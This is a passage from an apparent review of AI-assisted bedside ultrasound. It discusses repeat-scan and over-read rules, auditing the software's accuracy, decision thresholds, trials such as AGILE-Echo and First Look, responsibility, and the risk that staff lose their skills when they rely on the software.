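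Positive results need a rule too, as the ECG example shows, but people may be more tempted to accept a reassuring result. Elnaeem reports that the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment were more likely to accept a wrong suggestion that made a lesion look benign than one that made it look worse.

When a result doesn't fit, repeating the scan helps most if something changes, such as the angle, the patient's position or the person holding the probe. *Beyond the Image*, a review of bedside ultrasound in newborns, describes a baby with a collection of blood under the scalp. The clinician placed the probe directly over it, saw its reflection through the skull and suspected bleeding inside the head. A specialist scanned from the opposite side, where the reflection could not occur, and found a normal brain. A second scan from the first position would probably have shown the same false bleed.

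Software can also repeat an error that comes from the patient's anatomy or from how the developers trained it. A beginner may capture the same wrong view twice, since guidance did not improve the novices' heart views in the experiment by Lenning and colleagues.

Repeating a scan until the result looks right is risky. Suppose the software wrongly flags 15% of healthy people and its errors are independent from scan to scan. After three scans, 39% of healthy people will have had at least one positive result, and a clinician who expected disease could stop at that result. The rule should set the number of repeats in advance and specify how to handle conflicting results. Two conflicting results should normally count as "no result".

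In a remote over-read, a specialist checks the saved scan. The specialist can catch a wrong view or a misread clip, which the front-line clinician can't be expected to notice, but can't detect disease the clip didn't capture. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted POCUS* lists manual image review among the most time-consuming tasks for people who run bedside ultrasound programmes. Whether the review is worth that time depends heavily on the clinic.

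In the earlier worked example, 30% of patients at one clinic and 4% at the other had the condition. If an over-read takes five minutes, a specialist would need 52 hours to check the high-risk clinic's 625 negative scans and could find up to 30 missed cases, or one every 1.7 hours. Checking the low-risk clinic's 820 negatives would take 68 hours and find at most four missed cases, or one every 17 hours. The high-risk clinic therefore has a good case for over-reading every negative, while the low-risk clinic would do better to over-read those that conflict with the clinician's written impression, plus a random sample.

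The specialist should read the scan before seeing the software's result. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey of radiologists who read scans remotely, four of the 42 respondents without specialist training in brain imaging said they looked less thoroughly after the AI found no bleeding, while none of the 23 neuroradiologists did. People may not notice or admit that they are looking less carefully, so the true numbers could be higher.

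### Checks that only the service can make

Most of these safeguards will not catch errors that the AI makes on good scans without any warning. To find them, the service has to compare groups of results with those of a more accurate test.

Checks for wrong results should start before anyone relies on the software. A practical method is to use patients who already have an appointment for a full scan. The front-line clinician scans them first with the new tool, and the specialist then does the full scan without knowing the first result. This tests the clinic's own users, equipment and patients together, and shows how many patients get no result from the tool.

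The number of ill patients limits how precisely such a test can measure sensitivity. If the software finds 27 of 30 cases, its measured sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 73% to 98%. To include 30 cases, a clinic would need to scan about 100 people if 30% of its patients have the condition, or about 750 if 4% do. Testing people who have appointments for a full scan is quicker because more of them are likely to be ill, but their disease may also be more advanced and easier to detect.

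Once the tool is in use, positive results are fairly easy to audit because most of those patients have another test, and someone only has to send the result back to the clinic. Patients with negative results usually go home, so the clinic learns of a miss only if the patient returns, and perhaps not even then. An audit of positives alone would therefore count the software's false alarms but not its misses.

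Suppose a clinic gives full scans to 60 randomly chosen people with negative results and finds no missed cases. If 5% of negative results were wrong, the clinic would still have about a one-in-20 chance of finding none. The audit can therefore rule out only error rates above about 5% among negative results, which is useful in some clinics but of almost no use in others.

In the low-risk clinic, 4 of 820 negative results were wrong. At that rate, an audit of about 205 negatives would find one miss on average, but would have a 37% chance of finding none. The clinic would need to audit about 610 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. A program that called every patient normal would be wrong in only 4% of its negatives there, and an audit of 60 would find no misses about 9% of the time. A clinic like this can't rely on auditing negatives alone and also needs to test the software on people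 known to have the condition.

The clinic can also count how many patients the software flags each month, which takes almost no work. The software in that example flags 18% of patients, so a clinic that scans 100 people a month would expect about 18 positives. Chance alone would produce eight or fewer less than once in 200 months. A drop that large might instead come from a change in the patients, a damaged probe or a software fault.

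All of this depends on saved scans. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted POCUS* notes that many bedside examinations are never entered in the record. As with reviews of individual users, the audit should sample from all attempted scans, and some of the audited patients should be scanned again, not just have their old scans reread.

An algorithm's earlier good results may not apply after a software update. Elnaeem explains that US rules let makers change an algorithm within limits the regulator approved in advance, and says departments should recheck measurements after each new version. Hall quotes Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist, who warns that even experienced readers may overlook a change after an update if they are used to good performance. Clauser recommends regular tests on a separate set of cases that represents each institution's own patients.

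An ultrasound service could keep a test set of 100 saved scans with known answers, half of them abnormal. Staff run each new version of the software on the set before it goes into use, and an expert looks at every result that has changed. This will detect a change in how the software reads images, but not in how it guides the probe, so a few users should also scan volunteers. Some handheld devices may not accept saved clips, so the service should ask the maker to run the test for those. The service also needs to stop devices from updating themselves overnight.

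Incident reports can reveal problems that no one thought to test for. A useful report includes the clip, the software version, the clinician's written impression, the software's output and what the clinician did. Clinicians should also record why they overruled the software, because repeated similar reasons may indicate a fault. But people can report only the errors they notice, so a low number of reports is no evidence that silent errors are rare, and it is almost useless as a measure of errors in pregnancy dating.

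The service should decide in advance when to stop using the tool. In the low-risk clinic, it could stop if an audit of 60 negatives finds two or more misses. At the expected miss rate, that would happen by chance in about 3.5% of audits. But if the software stopped detecting the condition altogether, the audit would trigger a stop only about 70% of the time. The same rule would be useless in the high-risk clinic, because software working as expected would fail nearly four audits out of five. The clinic should therefore also stop using the tool after a failed update test, an unexplained drop in positives, or a single miss that caused serious harm, at least until someone has found the cause.

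The rule should name a person who can switch the software off without asking the maker or waiting for a committee. It should also specify which earlier patients to check again. If an update caused the fault, the clinic should recheck everyone scanned since the update. That could be hundreds of people if the clinic didn't test the new version first.

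## Deciding what a result may trigger

A service that audits its software learns roughly how often each result is right. It still has to decide what staff may do with a positive result that is right only 20% of the time, as in the low-risk clinic of the earlier examples. The decision depends on how much harm the action would do if the result were wrong. An unnecessary referral usually harms a patient much less than a dangerous drug they didn't need.

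### The threshold rule

Acting on a positive result helps patients who have the disease and costs something to those who don't. Let p be the probability that the patient has the disease, B the benefit of acting on a sick patient and H the harm of acting on a healthy one. Acting does more good than harm when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, which is the same as:

p > H ÷ (H + B)

*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) credits the rule to Pauker and Kassirer. In this rule, benefit is how much better a sick patient does with treatment than without it, after allowing for side effects, and harm is how much worse a healthy patient does with treatment.

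If the benefit is 20 times the harm, as it might be for some referrals, the threshold is 1 ÷ 21, or about 5%. If it is only twice the harm, as it might be for a risky drug, the threshold is 1 ÷ 3, or about 33%. These weights are illustrative. Suppose 100 patients have a positive result and 20 of them have the disease. If the harm to one healthy patient counts as one unit, referring all 100 produces 400 units of benefit and 80 of harm. Giving them all the drug produces 40 units of benefit and 80 of harm, so the same result justifies the referral but not the drug.

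Patients can reasonably have different thresholds. If a drug's side effects do one unit of harm to everyone who takes it, and the drug prevents three units of harm in a sick patient, its net benefit to that patient is two units and the threshold is 33%. For a patient who minds the side effects twice as much, the threshold rises to 67%, because the drug would do two units of harm if they were healthy and bring a net benefit of only one if they were sick.

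Preventive treatment needs a different calculation because the diagnosis is settled but the patient's future is uncertain. Djulbegovic and colleagues compare the patient's risk of a bad outcome with the drug's risk of harm divided by the share of bad outcomes it prevents. If a drug seriously harms one person in 100 and prevents a quarter of hospital admissions, someone who fears both equally should take it if their risk of admission is above 4%. So even a correct finding in a person without symptoms may not justify treatment.

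### When a better test is within reach

A clinician who can arrange a better test has a third option besides treating and doing nothing. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) sets two thresholds for this situation. The clinician neither tests nor treats below the lower threshold, treats without testing above the upper one, and tests and follows the result between the two.

Compared with treating nobody, using a full specialist scan with a sensitivity and specificity of 95% to decide who gets the risky drug would get it to 95% of sick patients, but also to 5% of healthy ones. Treating everybody would reach the remaining sick patients, but would also give the drug to every healthy patient. Everyone sent for the scan also has to travel, pay a fee and wait. The table shows that burden relative to the harm of taking the drug unnecessarily.

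| Burden of getting the full scan | Withhold the drug without scanning if disease is less likely than | Treat without scanning if disease is more likely than |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of the drug's harm | 4% | 89% |
| 30% of the drug's harm | 18% | 62% |
| 60% of the drug's harm | 33% | 33% |

In the high-risk clinic of the earlier examples, a positive result was right 72% of the time. If the full scan is down the corridor, the clinician should confirm the result before treating. If the burden of getting the scan is 30% of the drug's harm, treating at once is better. At 60%, the scan is never worth its burden, and the clinician should use the simple rule. Distance can therefore change the right decision even when the patient, the drug and the software's accuracy stay the same.

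### Sorting actions by the cost of an error

A clinic can't do this arithmetic for every patient, but it can sort its usual actions in advance. The weights below are again illustrative.

| Action | Cost if the result is wrong | When the action is justified |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the scan | A few minutes | The result is in doubt, within a limit set in advance |
| Refer for a full scan | A journey, a fee and worry | Disease is at least 5% likely (benefit 20 times the harm) |
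| Start a reversible treatment and review it soon | Side effects, and a delay in finding the real cause | Disease is at least 25% likely (benefit three times the harm) |
| Send the patient home | An untreated illness that gets worse out of sight | Disease is less than 1% likely (a missed case is 100 times as bad as an unneeded test) |
| Start a dangerous treatment | Serious injury or death from a drug the patient didn't need | Disease is at least 33% likely (benefit twice the harm), and no better test is available in time |

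The Swedish nurse's extra 40 mg of diuretic was a reversible treatment because she could lower the dose again at the two-week review. Clot-dissolving drugs for a suspected stroke belong in the last row of the table.

Sending a patient home on a negative result can be the riskiest use of the software, because a false negative can end the investigation. A false positive usually leads to another test, which can expose the mistake. A clinic may forget to set a limit for sending patients home because it doesn't look like a treatment.

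A negative result is enough to meet the 1% limit in the low-risk clinic, where it lowers the chance of disease from 4% to 0.5%. In the high-risk clinic, 4.8% of people with a negative result have the condition, almost five times the limit. A patient whose scan was unusable still has the original risk, which is above the limit in both clinics.

Two articles give opposite advice about software with similar accuracy. *Reinventing the echocardiography workflow*, a review, recommends the software from the Glasgow study for ruling out a weak heart, because 97% of its negative results were right. *AI-Augmented Point of Care Ultrasound in Intensive Care Unit Patients*, the study by Gallant and colleagues, concludes that its software was better at confirming a weak heart and urges caution when the software reports a normal heart.

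The difference comes mostly from the patients. In Glasgow, about 6% had a weak heart, and a negative result lowered the chance to about 3%. That could spare a stable outpatient a full scan if the clinic's referral threshold is 5%. But if 30% of patients had a weak heart, as could easily happen in intensive care, about 15% of those with a negative result from either program would still have one. Clinicians shouldn't use the same rule for sending people home in both settings.

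A normal result also covers only the problems the software checks for. *Artificial Intelligence–Enhanced Cardiac Point-of-Care Ultrasound* (2026) reports high sensitivity for weak left ventricles and valve disease but lower sensitivity for problems on the right side of the heart. A large clot in the lungs strains the right side, so a normal result is weak evidence against one of the most dangerous causes of breathlessness.

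### Does the software change what doctors do?

Most studies of these tools measure only accuracy. *The effect of AI-assisted bedside echocardiography on inpatient care* (Frydman, 2026) reports a trial that also measured decisions. Doctors without formal training in heart ultrasound scanned 281 patients in two internal medicine departments, half of them for worsening breathlessness and a fifth for chest pain. The doctors used an ordinary bedside device for the first two months, and for the next four they also had software that guided the scan and reported results.

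| | Without AI (110 patients) | With AI (171 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor reported a new finding | 34% | 43% |
| Scan led to a change in care | 20% | 32% |
| Patient had a formal echocardiogram in hospital | 43% | 27% |

The difference in new findings could be due to chance. The difference in changes to care was statistically significant, at one extra change for every nine scans. The 95% confidence interval runs from five to 57 scans, so the true effect could be large or barely noticeable. The abstract states that the echocardiogram rate was lower with AI, though it lists the two rates in the opposite order from its other comparisons.

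The groups came one after the other, so the doctors had up to two months of practice before they got the software, and the patients may also have changed. Frydman adjusted for differences between doctors and departments and analysed the trend over time, but two months is a short baseline. The doctors also knew whether they had AI, and they reported whether the scan had changed their plan, though assessors then verified these reports.

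A change in care is not necessarily correct. The 12-point difference is about 20 extra changes among the 171 patients. Suppose each change meant starting a drug that helps patients who need it twice as much as it harms those who don't. At least seven of the 20 patients would have to need the drug for the changes to do more good than harm. The trial did not measure how many of the changes were correct. Doctors may have changed care more often because they found more disease, because a result on the screen made them surer of what they saw, or because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

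The drop in formal echocardiograms is just as hard to judge. It saves specialists' time if the bedside results were right, but if they were wrong, patients missed the test most likely to expose the error. A better trial would give every patient a full scan and have experts who don't know where AI was used judge whether each decision was right.

### A randomised trial in rural Australia

The AGILE-Echo trial should provide stronger evidence about diagnosis. *Use of artificial intelligence-guided echocardiography to detect cardiac dysfunction* (Soh, Wright and colleagues) describes its design. In five rural and remote areas, researchers randomly assign adults to an AI-guided heart scan or to usual care, which includes referral for a standard scan. The participants have risk factors and trouble exercising, or a suspected valve problem. After a guided scan, the team excludes a heart problem,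 identifies one and starts treatment, or records the question as unresolved and arranges a standard scan.

The main outcome is a diagnosis of heart failure or valve disease within 12 months. More diagnoses in the AI group would suggest that guided scans find disease that usual care misses or finds later, but not that patients live longer or feel better. Among the first 157 participants, the AI group was slightly older, with a median age of 68 compared with 65. If that gap persists, it could produce a few extra diagnoses by itself.

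According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Use of Artificial Intelligence-Guided Echocardiography to assIst cardiovascuLar Patient managEment (AGILE-Echo)*, a non-expert at the clinic takes the images, and a central laboratory, not the software, measures and interprets them. A good result would support guided scanning with a remote expert, but it would not support letting a nurse act on an automated reading.

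Many patients may end up in the "unresolved" pathway, because beginners in rural Australia often failed to get usable images. *Evaluation of Implementation of Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Assisted Echocardiography in Clinical Practice* (Wright et al., 2025) reports that, among 109 of the trial's participants, those with a higher predicted risk of heart failure were more likely to have unusable images. The patients who most need an answer may therefore also be the most likely to have to travel to get it.

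The trial started in February 2023 and plans to enrol 612 people. Syfrah, a website that copies registry records, gave June 2026 as the expected completion date, but TrialX's *Use of Artificial Intelligence-Guided Echocardiography to assIst cardiovascuLar Patient managEment* still listed it as recruiting in May 2026. Anyone who joined that month would complete 12 months of follow-up in May 2027. No results appear to have been published by early December 2026.

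### When a correct scan leads nowhere

In First Look, an older trial that did not use AI, researchers trained staff at rural health centres in the Democratic Republic of Congo, Guatemala, Kenya, Pakistan and Zambia to scan pregnant women and refer those with complications. *Routine antenatal ultrasound in low- and middle-income countries* (Goldenberg, Nathan and colleagues) compared 28 areas that had this service with 28 that had standard care, with more than 23,000 births in each group.

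The main outcome combined maternal deaths and near-deaths, stillbirths and newborn deaths. Its rate was 1.09 times as high in areas with ultrasound as in areas without it (confidence interval 0.97 to 1.23). This result is compatible with no effect and makes a reduction of more than about 3% unlikely. Women with complicated pregnancies were no more likely to give birth in hospital in the areas with ultrasound.

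Poor reading of the scans probably doesn't explain this. *Including ultrasound scans in antenatal care in low-resource settings* (Swanson, Franklin and colleagues, 2019) reports that experts who reviewed stored images agreed with the health-centre staff's diagnosis 99.4% of the time. The reviewers could not see what the staff had failed to record, but neither could software that reads the same images.

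Many women dropped out between the scan and the treatment. In *Factors influencing referrals for ultrasound-diagnosed complications during prenatal care* (Franklin, Mirza and colleagues, 2018), staff referred 2,233 of 24,008 scanned women, and 1,587 of those referred went. The researchers also interviewed 510 women who had gone, and 121 of them had not given birth in a hospital. At those rates, of every 1,000 women scanned, 93 would get a referral, 66 would attend, and about 50 would give birth in a hospital. Some of the others no longer needed to, for example because the baby had turned.

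Swanson and colleagues describe what a referral can involve for a woman in Lukolis, a Kenyan community 20 km from the hospital, whose scan shows twins. She pays for a minibus and spends most of a day registering at the antenatal clinic, then learns that her confirmatory scan is the next morning. After that scan, the maternity ward tells her to come back when labour starts. She has to make three trips, or pay to stay in town.

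Of 190 interviewed women who had not completed their referral, 54 said they had tried. Some were told at the hospital to come back later, and others did not know where to go. Cost was the most common barrier for those who had not tried. Women who remembered being told whom to see were more likely to have attended, but this doesn't prove that the information helped, because women who planned to go may have remembered it better.

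*Obstetric ultrasound use in low and middle income countries*, a review, notes that the programme included emergency training for hospital staff. Swanson and colleagues conclude that health-centre staff had little power to change how hospitals received their patients. They suggest combining scans with maternity waiting homes, where women can stay near the hospital before the birth. They also accept another explanation, that the conditions the scans detected may cause too few deaths for better treatment to change the totals.

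The action threshold also rises when patients who are referred often go untreated. Suppose a referral's benefit is 20 times its harm when the patient gets treatment. If everyone who travels is treated, the threshold is 5%. If only half are treated, the average benefit falls to ten times the harm and the threshold rises to 9%. If only one in ten is treated, the threshold is 33%, the same as for the risky drug.

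### Three policies

When a clinic uses the software only for screening and referral, a positive result leads to a full scan and nothing else, and a negative result never cancels care that the patient would otherwise have had. No one receives a dangerous drug or goes home because of a software error, so even a high rate of false alarms is acceptable. In the student study by Kane and colleagues, nearly half of the people flagged did not have a weak heart, but the only consequence for them was another scan.

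First Look is the main evidence against relying on referral where hospitals can't respond. Referrals can also exceed a hospital's capacity. In the earlier example, 631 of every 1,000 people needed a full scan, and a hospital with room for ten extra scans a week would need more than a year to see them all.

Under a specialist over-read policy, the front-line clinician takes the scan but waits for a specialist to check a positive result before acting on it. The patient doesn't have to travel, and specialists read fewer scans than if they checked every one. In the high-risk clinic, over-reading the 375 positives per 1,000 patients would take about 31 hours at five minutes each.

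AI may reduce that workload. The review *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* describes a trial by He and colleagues with 3,495 heart scans. Cardiologists substantially changed 16.8% of AI's initial ejection fraction estimates and 27.2% of sonographers'. They took a median of 54 seconds with AI estimates and 64 with sonographers'. *AI-interpreted echocardiograms comparable to human reports, may halve reading time* (Buzby, 2026) reports on another trial, in which cardiologists could not tell AI drafts from human ones.

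These trials tested the reading of echocardiograms, not whether a nurse could safely act sooner, and AI may save less time with a beginner's clips. A specialist who starts from an AI draft is also less independent of the software, and independence is the main reason for the over-read. A clinic could use AI drafts to save time on routine scans and ask the specialist to read the scan without the draft when the software's result conflicts with the clinician's written impression.

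When the alternative is no scan, the case for acting on the software's result is that unaided clinicians are often wrong. Before scanning, the Hungarian general practitioners misjudged 31 of 102 patients. If a full scan is three weeks away and the patient is getting worse, waiting can also do harm. A clinician could instead combine the result with the bedside signs, start a reversible treatment and review the patient within days.

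No trial has shown that patients do better when a front-line clinician with no alternative acts on an automated reading alone. Frydman's trial comes closest, but its doctors worked in a hospital where they could still order a formal echocardiogram. A clinic may also decide too quickly that it has no alternative, since many clinics can telephone a specialist or treat on the history and examination. And a clinic that gets used to acting on the software's readings may stop pressing for a proper service.

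Much of the disagreement about these policies arises because people have in mind clinics that differ in delay, distance, the supply of specialists and the harm an error would do. Delay matters most when a result is probably right. If a positive result is right 72% of the time and a drug helps a sick patient twice as much as it harms a healthy one, treating 100 patients with positive results at once gives the 72 sick patients 144 units of benefit and the 28 healthy ones 28 units of harm. Even a perfect over-read would prevent only those 28 units of harm, so treating at once is better only if waiting would lose more than 19% of the drug's benefit (28 ÷ 144).

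Waiting a few hours would rarely lose that much in a stable patient with swollen legs, but it could in someone struggling to breathe. If a result is right only 20% of the time, giving everyone the drug does more harm than good, so even a very long delay can't justify it. A clinic can also use different policies for different actions. For example, it could let nurses adjust a diuretic based on the software's result but require an over-read before they start a new drug.

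### Intended use and responsibility

An intended-use statement sets out what a device is for, and usually which patients and users it is meant for. The regulator judges the evidence against that statement, so clearance for one use does not cover every decision a clinician might base on the result. According to Elnaeem, guidance systems are cleared for specific views, patient groups and types of user.

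The American documents described earlier set these limits narrowly. For example, the clearance for Butterfly's pregnancy-dating tool excludes acting on the date under any of the three policies. American regulators generally control what makers may claim, not how a doctor treats a patient, so use outside the statement isn't automatically illegal. But a clinician who uses the tool that way can't cite the clearance as evidence that the use was safe.

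Elnaeem found no framework that transfers responsibility for a report from people to software. According to legal analyses, the person who uses the device and the clinician who supervises them are responsible. In the United States, a physician usually signs the final report and the sonographer is responsible for image quality, while in the UK some sonographers sign their own reports. The EU's AI Act classes most AI in medical devices as high-risk and requires human oversight.

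These arrangements assume that someone involved can interpret the scan. If a nurse takes the images, software reads them and she changes a dose, no person has interpreted the scan. It would be unfair to hold her alone responsible for an error she could not have detected. The maker may be liable if the product was defective, but a program that misses 10% of cases, in line with its published sensitivity, is not obviously defective.

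The service can settle part of this before the first scan. A named senior clinician should sign a protocol that lists each result, the actions it permits and the patients it covers, and that marks any action outside the intended-use statement. The nurse is then responsible for following the protocol and for speaking up when a result doesn't fit the patient, while the senior clinician is responsible for the decision to let the nurse act on the software's results.

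## Keeping the skill to work without the software

If a clinic has to switch off its software, how well it can care for patients depends on what its staff can do unaided. Relying on the software can weaken that ability in three ways. Trained staff may lose skills they no longer use, which is called deskilling. Trainees who have always had the software may never acquire those skills. And a service may stop training or employing the people who could tell whether the software was right.

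A nurse who has never scanned has no skill to lose, but she may never learn to scan without the software. She could follow on-screen instructions for years and still be unable to find the heart without them. Similarly, a midwife who does many blind sweeps gets better at sweeping but doesn't learn to recognise a fetal head on the scan.

Over-reads and audits depend on specialists, who also need practice. In the student study by Kane and colleagues, experts reviewed only the scans that the software flagged or could not read. That saves a lot of time, but a trainee cardiologist who learned only from those scans would see few plainly normal hearts. Constant claims that machines outperform clinicians may also put students off clinical training, according to *Risks of automation in medicine* (Fournel, Feragen and Tolsgaard, 2026), a review that takes obstetrics as its main example.

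Nurses and midwives could lose bedside skills such as listening to a chest, checking legs for swelling or feeling which way a baby is lying. These skills also let them notice a wrong result. If they can get an answer from the screen in a minute, they may examine patients less carefully. Nobody seems to have measured whether this happens with AI ultrasound. But a nurse who hears crackles in a chest and then sees B-lines in the same place on the scan could become better at listening.

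### Experienced specialists on days without AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera. This evidence is indirect here because the doctors were specialists who already had the skill. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced polyp-highlighting software in late 2021. The software was switched on or off automatically by date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

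The researchers measured how often the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In the three months before the software was introduced, they found one in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, on days when the software was off, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference.

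The study had no comparison centres that went without AI over the same months, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In comments published by Science Media Centre (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the extra workload may explain the result. But the doctors had also stopped doing screening examinations, so their total workload may have risen less than the number of diagnostic colonoscopies did. A change in the kind of patient seems at least as likely an explanation, and the reason for the examination was unknown in 37% of cases.

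Detection on days with AI was 25.3%, higher than on days without it but lower than before the software arrived. Deskilling could produce this pattern if the software only partly made up for the lost skill. So could a new group of patients with fewer adenomas, because detection would then fall with or without AI. By the counts, the five female doctors account for about two-thirds of the fall, which could reflect local circumstances or chance. The average number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per patient did not change.

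A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no deskilling. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
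|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio for finding a polyp after AI compared with before was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish odds ratio of 0.69 lies below that interval, so a lasting loss of that size looks unlikely in Norway, although the two studies counted different things. The software had not improved the experienced Norwegians' detection, so they may also have had little to lose.

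The less experienced doctors kept little of the gain they made with the software once it was turned off. Their unadjusted results overstate what they kept, mostly because three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and those three had found fewer polyps than average from the start. Once the analysis allows for differences between doctors, the odds ratio is 1.03, or practically no change. The doctors also had nearly a year and a half of ordinary experience between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a small loss of skill.

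The trial doesn't directly rebut the Polish finding, as Pedersen and colleagues explain, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Yuichi Mori, an author of both papers, and his Norwegian colleagues suggest that any harm may fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish doctors may have been paying less attention on days without AI rather than losing their ability. An unexpected device failure in a clinic resembles the Polish situation, because staff who are used to AI help temporarily have to work without it.

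Reviews from autumn 2026 treat the question as open. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* calls the studies inconsistent. *Augmentation or erosion* classifies the Polish finding as a signal that needs confirming, although the nine studies it appraises do not include the Norwegian trial. Budzyń and colleagues describe their own work as hypothesis-generating in a reply to letters, including one by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025).

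### Whether ultrasound trainees learn from guidance

A trainee who scans well with guidance on may have learned a great deal or may just be following instructions, and only a test with guidance off can show which. Three randomised trials gave some beginners guidance and others an ordinary device, but they did not all test them in the same way.

| | 43 residents, 2021–2022 | 38 residents, 2023–2024 | 44 students and interns, 2022 |
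|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | Two weeks on hospital wards | Two weeks on hospital wards | A six-hour course |
| Guidance in the final test | Off | Probably off | On |
| Median or mean time, with and without guided practice | 57 and 85 seconds (one view) | 152 and 266 seconds (five views) | 401 and 348 seconds (nine views) |
| Image score, with and without guided practice | 4.5 and 2 | 15 and 11 | 67% and 64% |

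The 2021–2022 trial at Stanford University gives the clearest evidence of learning. Every resident took the final test without guidance, using the same ordinary probe. The unguided group had carried that model for two weeks, so if anything the equipment favoured them. The guided group was still faster and got better images, although the abstract gives its median time as 72 seconds instead of 57. On a separate quiz with saved clips, 85% of the guided group recognised a weakly pumping heart, compared with 50% of the unguided group.

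But the guided group had used their devices an average of 6.6 times, compared with 3.3 for the others. The guidance may have taught them directly, or it may have made scanning less frustrating so that they practised more. Five of the 22 guided residents also missed the final scanning test, compared with one of the 21 others. If those five were struggling, the guided group's result looks better than it should.

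The guided residents were no more confident in their scanning than the others, despite doing better. A service therefore can't rely on asking staff whether they still feel able to scan unaided.

In the 2023–2024 trial by Kumar and colleagues, the residents took the final test on a different device from the one they had carried, so the guided group probably worked without its usual guidance. *Limited Echocardiogram Acquisition by Clinicians Aided with Deep Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, gives the image scores in the table. The improvement covered five heart views, compared with one in the Stanford test.

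The Israeli course trial, *AI-enhanced guidance demonstrated improvement in novices’ Apical-4-chamber and Apical-5-chamber views* (2025), can't show whether participants learned the skill, because the guided group kept the software on during the test. Even with that help, their overall score was not significantly better than the unguided group's, and they took almost a minute longer. They scored higher on two apical views (88% compared with 76%), but the researchers compared about six groups of views, so one significant difference could easily be due to chance. Some participants reportedly ignored the guidance during the test.

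The two trials in residents suggest that guidance can teach a doctor to find standard views of a healthy volunteer's heart. Both compared guidance with practising alone without feedback, so they don't show that it can replace a teacher. Neither trial tested nurses or midwives, or checked whether the skill lasted once the doctors no longer had the guided device.

### Which work the software takes away

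*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted POCUS* argues that guidance helps beginners become proficient sooner because they can think about the clinical question instead of the controls. Feedback may also help. A beginner who sees the quality meter fall after tilting the probe knows at once that the movement was wrong, but might never find out when practising alone. Fournel and colleagues are generally wary of automation but approve of software that supports training, citing a study by Lei and colleagues in which assisted trainees reached the required standard for prenatal screening in fewer rounds of training.

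Fournel and colleagues worry about software that takes over clinicians' work, because some of that work may be how clinicians develop their skills. Developers often justify such software by saying that it frees clinicians from "time-consuming" tasks. Fournel and colleagues cite a study by Matthew and colleagues in which AI saved 7.62 minutes per fetal scan by finding the standard views and taking the measurements. A sonographer who finds those views unaided has to work out how the baby is lying and recognise each structure on the way. A trainee who leaves this to the software for hundreds of scans misses that many chances to learn what normal looks like.

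In the same study, the AI saved a satisfactory set of 13 views in 73% of scans, compared with 98% for manual scanning. Someone still has to get the missing views in the other scans, which are likely to be the harder ones. A trainee who has always left capturing views to the software will first try to do it by hand on difficult patients.

Fournel and colleagues have little direct evidence that trainees lose out in this way. They draw mainly on psychology, on studies of people writing essays with ChatGPT, and on aviation, where pilots became worse at making complex decisions as cockpits became more automated. None of this evidence shows how midwives' skills develop when they use ultrasound software. The argument is still hard to dismiss, because people are unlikely to become good at tasks they never do.

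The two sides may disagree partly because they have different software in mind. Guidance software leaves the beginner to move the probe and gives feedback, while software that marks polyps does part of the searching. This difference would fit the results, since the residents seem to have kept their gains and the less experienced Norwegian doctors did not. But the studies differ in too many other ways to prove it. The Stanford device also labelled structures and estimated the ejection fraction, yet its users became better at recognising a weak heart.

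Software could help while leaving more of the work to the user. Fournel and colleagues quote Stephen Casner, who studied pilots and thought it backwards to have people monitor computers when computers could monitor people. An ultrasound program could let the user look for the view first and give instructions only after 30 seconds without success. It could also have the user enter an estimate before it displays its result. Both ideas would need testing, since a beginner might just wait for the instructions.

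### Practising and testing with the software off

Van de Sande and colleagues argue that giving tasks to AI is harmless as long as institutions keep the abilities they need when it fails or misleads. They recommend deliberate practice with AI turned off and separate audits of performance with and without it. In a letter published alongside theirs, Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend similar practice for trainees, with structured tests of competence. These recommendations are opinions, and no trial has shown that such a scheme preserves skill or helps patients. The scheme below, which adapts them to front-line clinics, is also untested.

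A clinic first has to decide which skills are worth keeping. A midwife needs to know enough to notice some of the tool's failures and to look after patients until it is working again, but she doesn't need to learn full fetal biometry.

| Tool | What staff should still be able to do without it |
|---|---|
| Guided heart scan | Find at least one standard view and recognise when it shows the wrong slice |
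| Automated lung reading | Count B-lines on a clear clip and examine the chest |
| Blind-sweep dating | Take a menstrual history, measure fundal height and check the heartbeat |
| Portable MRI | Recognise the signs of a stroke and arrange an urgent transfer for CT |

Twice a month, each user could scan a stable patient without the software's guidance and then repeat the scan with it. The patient still gets the benefit of the software, and the user sees what she missed. This takes the time of one extra scan. Users in quiet clinics can practise on colleagues instead. When the software also reads the scan, users can get some practice by writing down their own impression before seeing the result, which is also a useful safeguard.

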